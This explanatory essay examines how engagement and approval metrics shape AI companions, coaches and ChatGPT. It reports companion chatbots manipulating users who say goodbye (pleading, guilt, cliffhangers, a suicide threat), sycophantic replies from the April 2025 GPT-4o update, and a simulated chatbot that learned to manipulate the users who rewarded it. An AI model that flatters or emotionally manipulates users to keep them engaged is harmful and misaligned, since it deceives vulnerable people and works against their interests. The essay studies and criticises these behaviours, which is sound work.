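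Users came back about 88 per cent of the time even after giving the coach one star, so a return visit was not a good sign that they had liked the last session. McAlister and colleagues suggest that these users may have needed help and had few other places to get it. Some were probably also regular users having one bad session. In a statistical model, each extra star was associated with 35 per cent higher odds of returning, but the model covered only 39 per cent of sessions because many people skipped the ratings or the sign-up questions.

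People could also choose words to describe a session, including "life-changing", which 682 people chose an average of nearly four times each. They may have been sincere, but nobody can know right after a 16-minute chat whether it has changed their life.

McAlister and colleagues work for a research firm that Mental pays, and Huberty, who runs it, also led the studies of Calm's mood check-in. But they acknowledge the main gap, which is that users who return often may be relying too much on the coach rather than learning new skills or changing their behaviour. They say future research should use validated measures of outcomes.

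### Do companions make people less lonely?

Researchers have tested companions' effect on loneliness more directly, with mixed results. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, cite their earlier finding that companions relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In part of that research, 314 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

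In *AI Companion Apps, Loneliness, and the Way Back to Humans*, Chou gives a second-hand account of a less favourable trial. For two weeks, nearly 300 first-year university students either chatted daily with a chatbot built to be an ideal friend, texted a randomly assigned human partner, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students felt about as close to the chatbot as others did to their human partners. But only those who texted a person ended the study less lonely, and the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

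Both findings could be right if a chat brings relief that soon wears off, which is how Chou, a professional designer of motivation systems, interprets the evidence. Return visits would then be an especially poor guide to whether a companion helps, because someone whose loneliness comes back every evening has a reason to open the app every evening. A texting partner may also become a friend.

A relationship with an AI companion may also take time and energy away from relationships with people. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites a randomised trial that found this effect in some groups. That would be a poor result for an app that promises to help users reconnect with their friends.

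De Freitas doesn't think the benefits have to come with the harms. Karpas (2026) reports in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* that De Freitas's work on loneliness led him to look for ways companions might foster an unhealthy attachment. He and his colleagues chose to study what happens when people say goodbye, because a goodbye makes it clear that the user wants to leave.

### How six apps answered a goodbye

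People often say goodbye to a chatbot, as they would to a person. De Freitas and colleagues searched three collections of chatbot conversations for phrases such as "ttyl" and found farewells in 12 to 23 per cent of the conversations. In the longest conversations, the share was over half. A goodbye lets the company know that the user is about to leave.

To see how popular apps responded, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play a user and exchange four messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two of the researchers judged which replies were emotionally manipulative.

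| App | Shows adverts | Sells premium extras | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

The headline figure of 37.4 per cent is the average for the first five apps. With Flourish included, it would be 31 per cent.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" A fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and another fifth pressed the user with questions. Sixteen per cent hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie the chatbot claimed to have taken. In 13 per cent, the chatbot wrote as if the user could not leave without its permission, and 3 per cent ignored the goodbye. (These add up to more than 100 per cent because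 some replies used more than one tactic.)

Some of these replies are fairly mild, such as "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might say to a guest. The two harshest kinds, in which the companion claims to be hurt or refuses to let the user go, made up at most 13 per cent of all replies from the five apps. That is still a lot, given that the users had exchanged only four messages with the companion.

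The differences between apps don't consistently match how they make money. PolyBuzz and Talkie show adverts and had the highest rates, but Chai also shows adverts and had the lowest rate of the five, even though the company had publicly described choosing replies to keep people talking. The characters may explain part of the differences. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and some of these may have been possessive lovers because their fans wanted that.

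Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit. None of its 200 audited replies were manipulative, so its true rate is probably below 1.5 per cent. A companion app can therefore respond to goodbyes without manipulating users. But Flourish differs from the other apps in its purpose, users and income, and the audit can't show which of these differences explains the result.

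Replika's 31 per cent is hard to reconcile with its promise not to keep people in the app. However, the company rebuilt the app in 2026, after the audit, and the new version may respond differently to goodbyes.

### What the replies did

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. They paid 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges, imagined it had happened on an app they used, and rated how likely they were to stop using the app.

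| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says "you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

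All five manipulative replies kept people chatting for longer. Hinting that they would miss something worked best, and De Freitas and colleagues report that it raised the number of messages up to 14-fold. The multiple is so large partly because people who got a plain goodbye sent only about one message for every four people. The best tactic added 82 seconds of chatting.

Manipulative replies to goodbyes would barely change an app's average conversation length. Suppose 23 per cent of conversations include a goodbye, 37 per cent of goodbyes get a manipulative reply, and each such reply adds the full 82 seconds. The average conversation would last about 7 seconds longer, though a large app could probably still detect a gain that small in an A/B test. Most of the extra time would come from people having long conversations, since they are the most likely to say goodbye.

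In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so users don't need to be attached to a companion to want to know what it was about to say.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

Participants also rated how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain why they sent more messages after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that their answers were short and sharp. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra use.

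This kind of analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because people rated their feelings only after they had finished chatting. But the experiment that varied the length of the conversation supports the conclusion about enjoyment. People who got the hint were 15 to 18 points more curious on a 100-point scale than those who got a plain goodbye, but both groups rated their expected enjoyment of continuing at 56 to 58 points. The hint didn't make continuing the chat more attractive, though people didn't find the prospect unpleasant either.

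The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. When Jessie grabbed one participant by the arm, they offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others were less patient, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" All of these messages would raise the app's engagement figures, even those from people trying to leave.

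### The tactic that people don't resent

The grabbed arm, the plea not to leave and the pressing question made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. The other two replies, the hint that worked best and the remark about leaving already, did not. People were guessing about an imaginary app after reading two lines of text, so their answers may not predict what people would do after months with a companion they liked.

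De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when a chatbot uses the hint. His own data suggest something slightly different, since people who read the hint rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, though it didn't put them off the app. People may also find the manipulation easier to spot when a researcher asks about it than during a chat.

Complaints and cancellations would give a company little reason to drop cliffhangers, its most effective tactic. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, De Freitas warns app makers that the harsher replies risk lost customers, bad publicity and lawsuits. He suggests that they stop using these tactics or "consider maybe only using some of them". A company that took the second option would give up the pleading and keep the cliffhangers, which would help its reputation more than it would help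 users who wanted to leave.

### Where the replies come from

De Freitas and colleagues could not tell what led the apps to send such replies. The replies might have come from training, from developers' instructions to the chatbots, or from unintended side effects of fine-tuning. The designers might not know how common the replies are.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible causes of harmful behaviour in companions but doesn't test them. Companies may optimise for engagement, but they may also train chatbots on text that contains the behaviour, or try to make a character seem to have real feelings. Lovers in novels and films often beg each other to stay, so a chatbot could learn to plead from such text without anyone rewarding it for keeping users.

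Training on engagement could easily make this worse. Under the simplest version of Chai's "continues" label, "Please don't leave" would get a 1 whenever someone answered "Sorry, I have to go", while "Goodbye, take care" would usually get a 0. But the audit doesn't show that training had this effect, and Chai's low rate is a reason not to assume it.

### Companions that resist a break-up

A user's attempt to leave a chatbot for good matters more than a goodbye at the end of an evening. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats.

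One woman had used Replika for support and decided to delete it after her exam because she no longer needed it. This was as good an outcome as a self-improvement app could have. But she said her farewell conversation with the companion "made me second-guess everything", and she wondered whether to keep the app. Another woman tried to leave a Character.ai companion that had become possessive, and it threatened to kill itself. The threat frightened her, and she is now scared to try another AI relationship.

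A third participant described the clearest link to spending. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her and she would have to win him back. Winning him back quickly used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more.

The same woman once told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that backing away was "actually a very smart thing to do", because she was protecting herself from getting hurt. She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often. The reply may have been kind on a bad day, but it would be bad coaching if the companion regularly answered her this way.

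Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users. The interviews make this plausible but can't establish it, because they show what people experienced, not what designers intended. Another user had created the character who threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come from the role. Six of the 16 participants used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok rather than companion apps. The researchers recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some people who had already posted about their relationships, so dramatic stories are probably over-represented. The study can't show how often companions resist a break-up.

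Some companions also gave better advice. When the Replika user said she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that she should, but added that she would always have it.

Knox and colleagues point out that relationships with AI companions have no natural endpoint, and that some Replika users feel guilty about abandoning theirs. They suggest borrowing an idea from Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s. Neglected Tamagotchis died, which upset children, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and moved out. An AI coach could similarly say goodbye after a user finishes an exam or runs 10 kilometres for the first time.

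### Coaches and signs of addiction

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that suggests an AI coach may not be safer than an AI lover, even though people go to a coach for a purpose. The researchers collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about chatbots and companions, and used a language model to extract 8,207 exchanges. The model classified each companion by role, such as friend, soulmate or coach, and checked for six signs of behavioural addiction, including using the chatbot to manage one's mood, being unable to quit, and disruption to relationships, work or personal goals.

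Coaches accounted for 13 per cent of the exchanges. The model detected signs of disruption to daily life in 25 per cent of these, the highest share reported for any role, compared with 19 per cent for guardians and 17 per cent for friends. Exchanges with romantic partners stood out for signs of mood management (38 per cent) and strong attachment (15 per cent). People credited coaches with practical benefits, including personal growth and help with tasks.

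This is weak evidence that coaches are addictive. People go to a coach because something in their life is going wrong, and a model reading a short post could easily mistake that problem for one the chatbot caused. The threshold for addiction was also low. One person joked about sending her AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and then blushing at her desk, "completely distracted at work", and Agarwal and colleagues count this as two signs. When they checked a sample against human judgements, the model was right about the signs 80 per cent of the time.

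The percentages are also shares of Reddit exchanges, not of users. Someone who quietly uses a coach for a month and then stops has little reason to post. The researchers warn that their data may over-represent people with extreme experiences, and they didn't follow anyone over time. Their result is a good reason to study coaches as carefully as romantic companions, but it doesn't show how likely a new user is to get into trouble.

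One of the posts also shows why a companion that sends people back to their friends might be unpopular. A user who had enjoyed affectionate chats with a companion called Riku told it about something good that had happened. Riku thanked the user but said they also needed to meet people and tell real people their story. The user was "in shock" at this reply, which is close to what Replika now promises to do.

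## ChatGPT: user approval and return visits as signals of success

OpenAI built ChatGPT as a general assistant, not a companion, but by spring 2025 many people were asking it for what the company called "deeply personal advice". OpenAI was judging new versions partly by whether users approved of them and came back. That April, it relied partly on these signals when it decided to release a version that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

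### The April 2025 update

OpenAI finished rolling out the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April. Users immediately complained that it praised everything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the model even encouraged a user who jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe". Researchers call such excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of its two post-mortems, that the model was also validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

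Like Meta, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its chatbot. It combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed the chatbot's memory and incorporated fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

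Changes that look harmless one at a time can together lead training to favour flattery. In an invented example, a man asks whether he should quit his job to open a café, and the model drafts an honest reply and a flattering one. The honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on a signal for users' approval, while the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If approval counts for a quarter of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.725 to 0.65. If another change then raises the weight on approval to a half, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65, and training starts to favour it.

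Meta decided that models predicting a thumbs-up were too easy to exploit in this kind of training. OpenAI still considers such ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version in A/B tests and seemed to like it. These tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, none of which detects flattery well. Someone told that her plan is brilliant can't tell from that reply whether the chatbot would praise any plan. The person who proposed the cereal café could tell, because the idea was deliberately bad. OpenAI could also have tried deliberately bad ideas on the new version, but its release process did not yet include a test for sycophancy.

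Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The company says they were more worried about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI went with its good test results over a few people's unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

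On Sunday night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

### The part played by daily return

In its post-mortems, OpenAI emphasises that people liked the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that it also brought people back. Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

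Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues objected because they were used to judging their work by whether it impressed people as research. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day and week had become an important measure of success.

Asked about this, OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong said that the company aims to help users "thrive and reach their goals", and that it tracks whether they return because return visits show that ChatGPT is useful. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement". HH is a problem for this defence, because people returned to it more and OpenAI itself decided that it was worse for them. But the employees gave no figure for the increase, and nobody knows how long it would have lasted. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, much of the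 extra appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots wore off within a month.

The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version, a March release known as GG, which OpenAI kept because it was better at maths, science and coding. If the company had compared HH only with GG, it would have been using a baseline that was already too sycophantic.

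### What OpenAI says it optimises for

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It said it also tracks how many people return each day, week or month, and takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It said that spending less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT had worked.

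This is a better standard than next-day return, which Duolingo's CURR measures. Someone who uses ChatGPT every Sunday to plan the week's meals counts as a returning user under a weekly or monthly measure, but a next-day measure would record a failure every Monday. OpenAI also describes return as one sign of success among others, whereas Duolingo gave a team the job of raising it. But a monthly measure still counts against a chatbot that solves someone's problem for good and in favour of one that someone consults every night about a worry it never helps them resolve. The difference from Duolingo also narrowed within weeks. In October 2025, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5 per cent increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

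Turley complained in that message that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI responded by letting people choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly". This is reasonable for people who simply prefer a warmer tone, but some users may not realise that they are also choosing how often the chatbot disagrees with them.

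Alongside the August statement, ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions. A team interested only in time spent or return visits would have little reason to do this. OpenAI also said that the chatbot should help a person think through a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer it directly. That seems right for an aspirant, whose helpers are supposed to assist her own work.

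OpenAI already had evidence that heavy use can be a bad sign. It had run a month-long study with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, following 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more, so the study doesn't show that it harmed them. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat frequent use as proof that someone is thriving.

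### Advertising since January 2026

OpenAI made a firmer promise about time when it announced plans to show adverts to users on its free and cheapest tiers. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also promises that adverts will not influence answers or appear near health, mental health or politics, but it makes no promise about return visits.

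An opinion column published by Advisor Perspectives (2026) argues that the pledge on time is harder to keep than the others. Communicate reports that Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has also questioned whether the company will keep to its principles given the commercial incentives that adverts create. OpenAI's head of monetisation has said that the company puts user trust above revenue in its decisions.

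The advertising incentives have grown quickly. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that adverts were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and ran in more than 40 countries. In October, OpenAI introduced a more visual advert format in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), which put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week.

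These adverts may give OpenAI less reason to prolong conversations than television and social media companies have to prolong viewing. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, so somebody who asks one question about running shoes and buys a pair could earn OpenAI more than somebody who chats about loneliness for two hours. But the system picks adverts to suit the current conversation, and every new conversation is another chance to show one. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise about time and still earn more by getting people to come back more often.

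OpenAI said in August that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "remained strong" as adverts spread, but it gave no figures. Neither that announcement nor the January one gives the number of people who did what they came to do, or describes how users were faring. After GPT-5's release, the company estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these were about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates are useful for spotting crises, but they don't show whether the other 99 per cent of users are getting closer to what they want.

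### People prefer replies that make them less willing to apologise

The GPT-4o episode suggests that people approve of flattery, but it can't show how flattery affects them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested those effects in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to a plan of analysis in advance.

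In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, more realistic experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after a sycophantic reply, in points on seven-point scales.

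| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Sycophantic replies raised quality ratings and people's intention to return, the two kinds of signal that OpenAI had relied on, but made people less inclined to apologise or change. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one.

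In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The second group rated the AI lower and trusted it less, but flattery swayed them just as much as the first.

The main weakness is that the study compared a flattering chatbot only with a critical one. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed the live chatbot to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse. Few people would want to return to a chatbot that condemned whatever they had done, so they might prefer flattery to a fair-minded reply by a much smaller margin. The critical chatbot may also have pushed people towards apologising, which would explain some of the gap in willingness to apologise. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral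 version, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated.

The experiments also measured intentions after a single conversation, not whether people apologised or came back. Still, they isolate a conflict that matters for self-improvement. A man trying to become a more patient father has reason to want to know when he has been unfair, but he may not enjoy hearing it on the evening of the argument. If he rates the reply that evening, his rating may mostly reflect how it felt to read.

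Flattery was common in ordinary models too. The researchers gave 11 of them forum posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models that included GPT-4o and GPT-5, so current models may behave differently.

### How users rated harmful conversations with Claude

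Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in real use. The team, most of whom work at Anthropic or with outside research groups, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They considered a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs were inaccurate, her value judgements were not authentically her own, or her actions did not fit her values. Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

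Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort someone's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). But the risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the sort people have with a companion or coach. Around 8 per cent of these carried a moderate or severe risk of any kind, compared with under 1 per cent of conversations about software development.

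Some users had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, including emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before sending. They sent the messages with few changes and came straight back for the next one, without learning to write their own. These users would score highly on any measure of engagement. Yet other people who had sent messages drafted by Claude told it they regretted doing so, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

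The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, whether the risk was of distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions. When the harm seemed to have become real, ratings were still above average if people had apparently come to believe something false. They were well below average if people had acted or judged against their own values, probably because the researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret.

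So approval can pick up only the harm that people notice. Someone who regrets a text message can say so, but someone who now wrongly believes that her colleagues are plotting against her may be grateful to the chatbot that agreed with her. This seriously limits how far anyone can rely on the ratings of aspirants, who are poor judges of their own progress early on.

The ratings don't prove that users prefer disempowering replies. People rated whole conversations, and they might have liked a more careful reply just as much. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. In a further experiment, the researchers took a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply did not much change how often the answers were disempowering.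 A broader reward signal may therefore avoid the worst effects of training on user approval alone, but not correct the problem.

### Users whom averages overlook

In a 2024 simulation by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot trained on user approval learned to manipulate the 2 per cent of users who rewarded it for doing so. The next year's GPT-4o update was a real case of user feedback making a chatbot worse, in a product with 500 million weekly users. Its fault was easier to see than the simulated one because it flattered everybody, including OpenAI's testers and users who were joking. A chatbot that flattered only the people most likely to believe it might have passed the testers' check as well as the A/B test.

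Neither OpenAI's post-mortems nor the study of Claude shows such targeting in a real product. But serious harm to a small group is hard to see in averages, whatever its cause. If an update made every user with possible signs of psychosis or mania return daily, OpenAI's estimate implies that the share of users returning each day would rise by at most 0.07 percentage points. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, but nobody would have found them by looking at average approval.

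### When approval and return are good evidence

For much of what people do with ChatGPT, coming back is a good sign. A learner who has become fluent no longer needs a language app, but a general assistant that has finished one task can still help with a different one, so success doesn't remove the reason to return. Users can also judge many of the results for themselves, such as whether a formula works in a spreadsheet or a letter gets a refund.

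That argument is strongest for tasks with quick, visible results, and the mix of tasks is changing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1 per cent of requests. Users can tell within an hour whether advice on fixing a tap worked, but they may not know whether advice on leaving a job was right until years after they rated the reply.

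There is also a strong case for taking approval seriously, because users know things about their own lives that no developer does. The alternative is often to rely on the taste of a few employees. OpenAI's testers were right about HH, but they struggled to say what was wrong with it, and a company that blocked every update its staff found slightly off would probably block some good ones. The public's reaction was also user feedback, and within a weekend it exposed what the A/B tests had missed. The people who complained had seen many examples of the chatbot's praise, including praise given to others, whereas users pressing a thumbs-up button had usually seen only the praise they received themselves.

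## Measures and rules that could replace engagement as the target

Even a company that wanted only to make its users better off could misjudge whether it was succeeding if it relied on usage logs, however many it collected. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, comparing the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The guest may have loved the crisps or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl, and the host couldn't tell which by measuring more precisely how much the guest ate.

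### A model of heavy use with high or low value

In their model, a user goes through a stream of items such as videos or posts. In a conversation with an AI companion, the items could be replies. If an item appeals to the user's impulsive side, she goes on to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, her considered side decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues judge her welfare by her considered aims, using four quantities:

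- *p*, or moreishness, is the chance that an item hooks her impulsive side.
- *q*, or span, is the chance after each item that she still has something to gain from another.
- *v* is the average value of an item to her while she is still gaining.
- *W* is the value of what she would otherwise do in the time an item takes.

A visit has two stages. At first she benefits from the items. This stage lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each worth *v* − *W* to her. Then she has had all she wanted, but stays for as long as impulse keeps her there. That lasts another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs her *W*. So:

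expected use = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose Nadia and Owen use the same AI coach. Nadia wants a training plan for a 10-kilometre run, which takes a while to work out. Owen wants a quick opinion on a job application, but finds it hard to stop using the coach. For both, *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| | Nadia | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Span (*q*) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
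| Moreishness (*p*) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Replies that were useful | 10 | 2 |
| Replies read after that | 1 | 9 |
| Total replies | 11 | 11 |
| Welfare | +9 | −7 |

Nadia and Owen each have 11 replies in the log. Data from a million more such visits would give the company a more precise average, but would not distinguish users like Nadia from users like Owen.

Owen's case needs one assumption that Kleinberg and colleagues don't make, which is that he underestimates how hard it will be to stop. In their model, users correctly estimate what a visit will be worth, so Owen would foresee the loss and stay away. If he instead thinks his *p* is 0.5, like Nadia's, he expects to gain 1 and opens the app.

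People who do foresee the loss can surprise a company in a different way. As content becomes more moreish, their use rises steadily, which looks like success, until a visit is no longer worth it to them and they quit.

Moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose the coach becomes wittier, which makes each reply more valuable to Nadia and harder to resist, so that *v* = 2 + *p*. Her welfare is 10 when *p* is 0, peaks at 14.7 when *p* is about 0.68, and falls to zero at about 0.95. Her use keeps rising, from 10 replies to 12 and then to nearly 30. As with the difficulty of the invented language lessons, all of the changes raise engagement, but only the early ones help her.

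Use can also rise without any appeal to impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. A coach that spread one evening's advice over a week would also increase use.

Some other usage data helps show whether impulse is keeping people in an app. If visits get longer while fewer people choose to visit, the content has probably become harder to stop consuming. If many people leave as soon as an app suggests a break, impulse was probably keeping them there, so OpenAI could learn from how users respond to ChatGPT's break reminders. But these signs wouldn't identify a learner who opens an app every day, stops easily and wrongly believes she is learning Spanish.

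### Testing skill or health directly

The most direct alternative is to measure the result outside the app, with a language test, a blood test or a fitness test. In the Hong Kong diabetes trial, it took a blood test to show that the extra walking had brought no detectable improvement in blood sugar.

A company can't evaluate every new button this way, but it could use test scores to check measures that are easier to collect, such as engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using user surveys for the same purpose. If the changes that raised engagement over the past year also tended to raise test scores, engagement is a reasonable guide for now. If they tended to lower scores, the company should rely on engagement less.

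Social media companies have some experience optimising for more than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Facebook once showed a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality controls, such as the one that demotes clickbait. These users were more active than others after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time had fallen 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was growing. Most tests of new features run for only one or two weeks, so their results would have favoured clickbait.

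These cases suggest that quality can pay for itself if a company waits. That argument is weaker for self-improvement apps, because a better Spanish course might let people finish and leave sooner.

Companies can inflate test results by teaching only what is tested or by choosing who takes the test. An outside examiner who picked both the questions and the people to test would prevent most of this. But while exams exist for skills like Spanish, there is no equivalent for being a calmer person or a better friend.

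### Progress on goals that users set

For those aims, a company could follow up as suggested earlier for Meta's characters, and judge its product by how many users got what they had said they wanted.

There is little evidence that companies could tune a product this way. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom move users' satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect. That may be partly because people's overall wellbeing depends on much besides their feed. Asking users about their own goals should give a clearer signal than asking how happy they are.

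The easiest way to cheat on a measure of whether users reach their goals is to encourage modest ones. An app that suggests "practise for three minutes a day" will have more users who succeed than one that suggests "hold a conversation". Recording people's goals before the app suggests any would prevent this. The company should also count people who don't answer the follow-up as unknown rather than leave them out.

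### Regret and reflective endorsement

Another approach is to ask people what they think of their own use. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents an invented argument between technology executives about how to do this. One wants to interrupt users occasionally and ask how much they are doing what they most want to do. Another points out that people often regret what they wanted at the time, and would rather show them a timeline of their past activity and ask how well it matches their ideals. The second method comes closer to measuring reflective endorsement, which is a person's approval of their own use after informed thought.

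Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they want to spend on a platform and comparing that with how long they do spend. Owen would report nine unwanted replies and Nadia one. But a company shouldn't simply minimise unwanted use, because people who never open the app have none. Nadia also has none with the dullest version of her coach, but she is better off with a wittier one.

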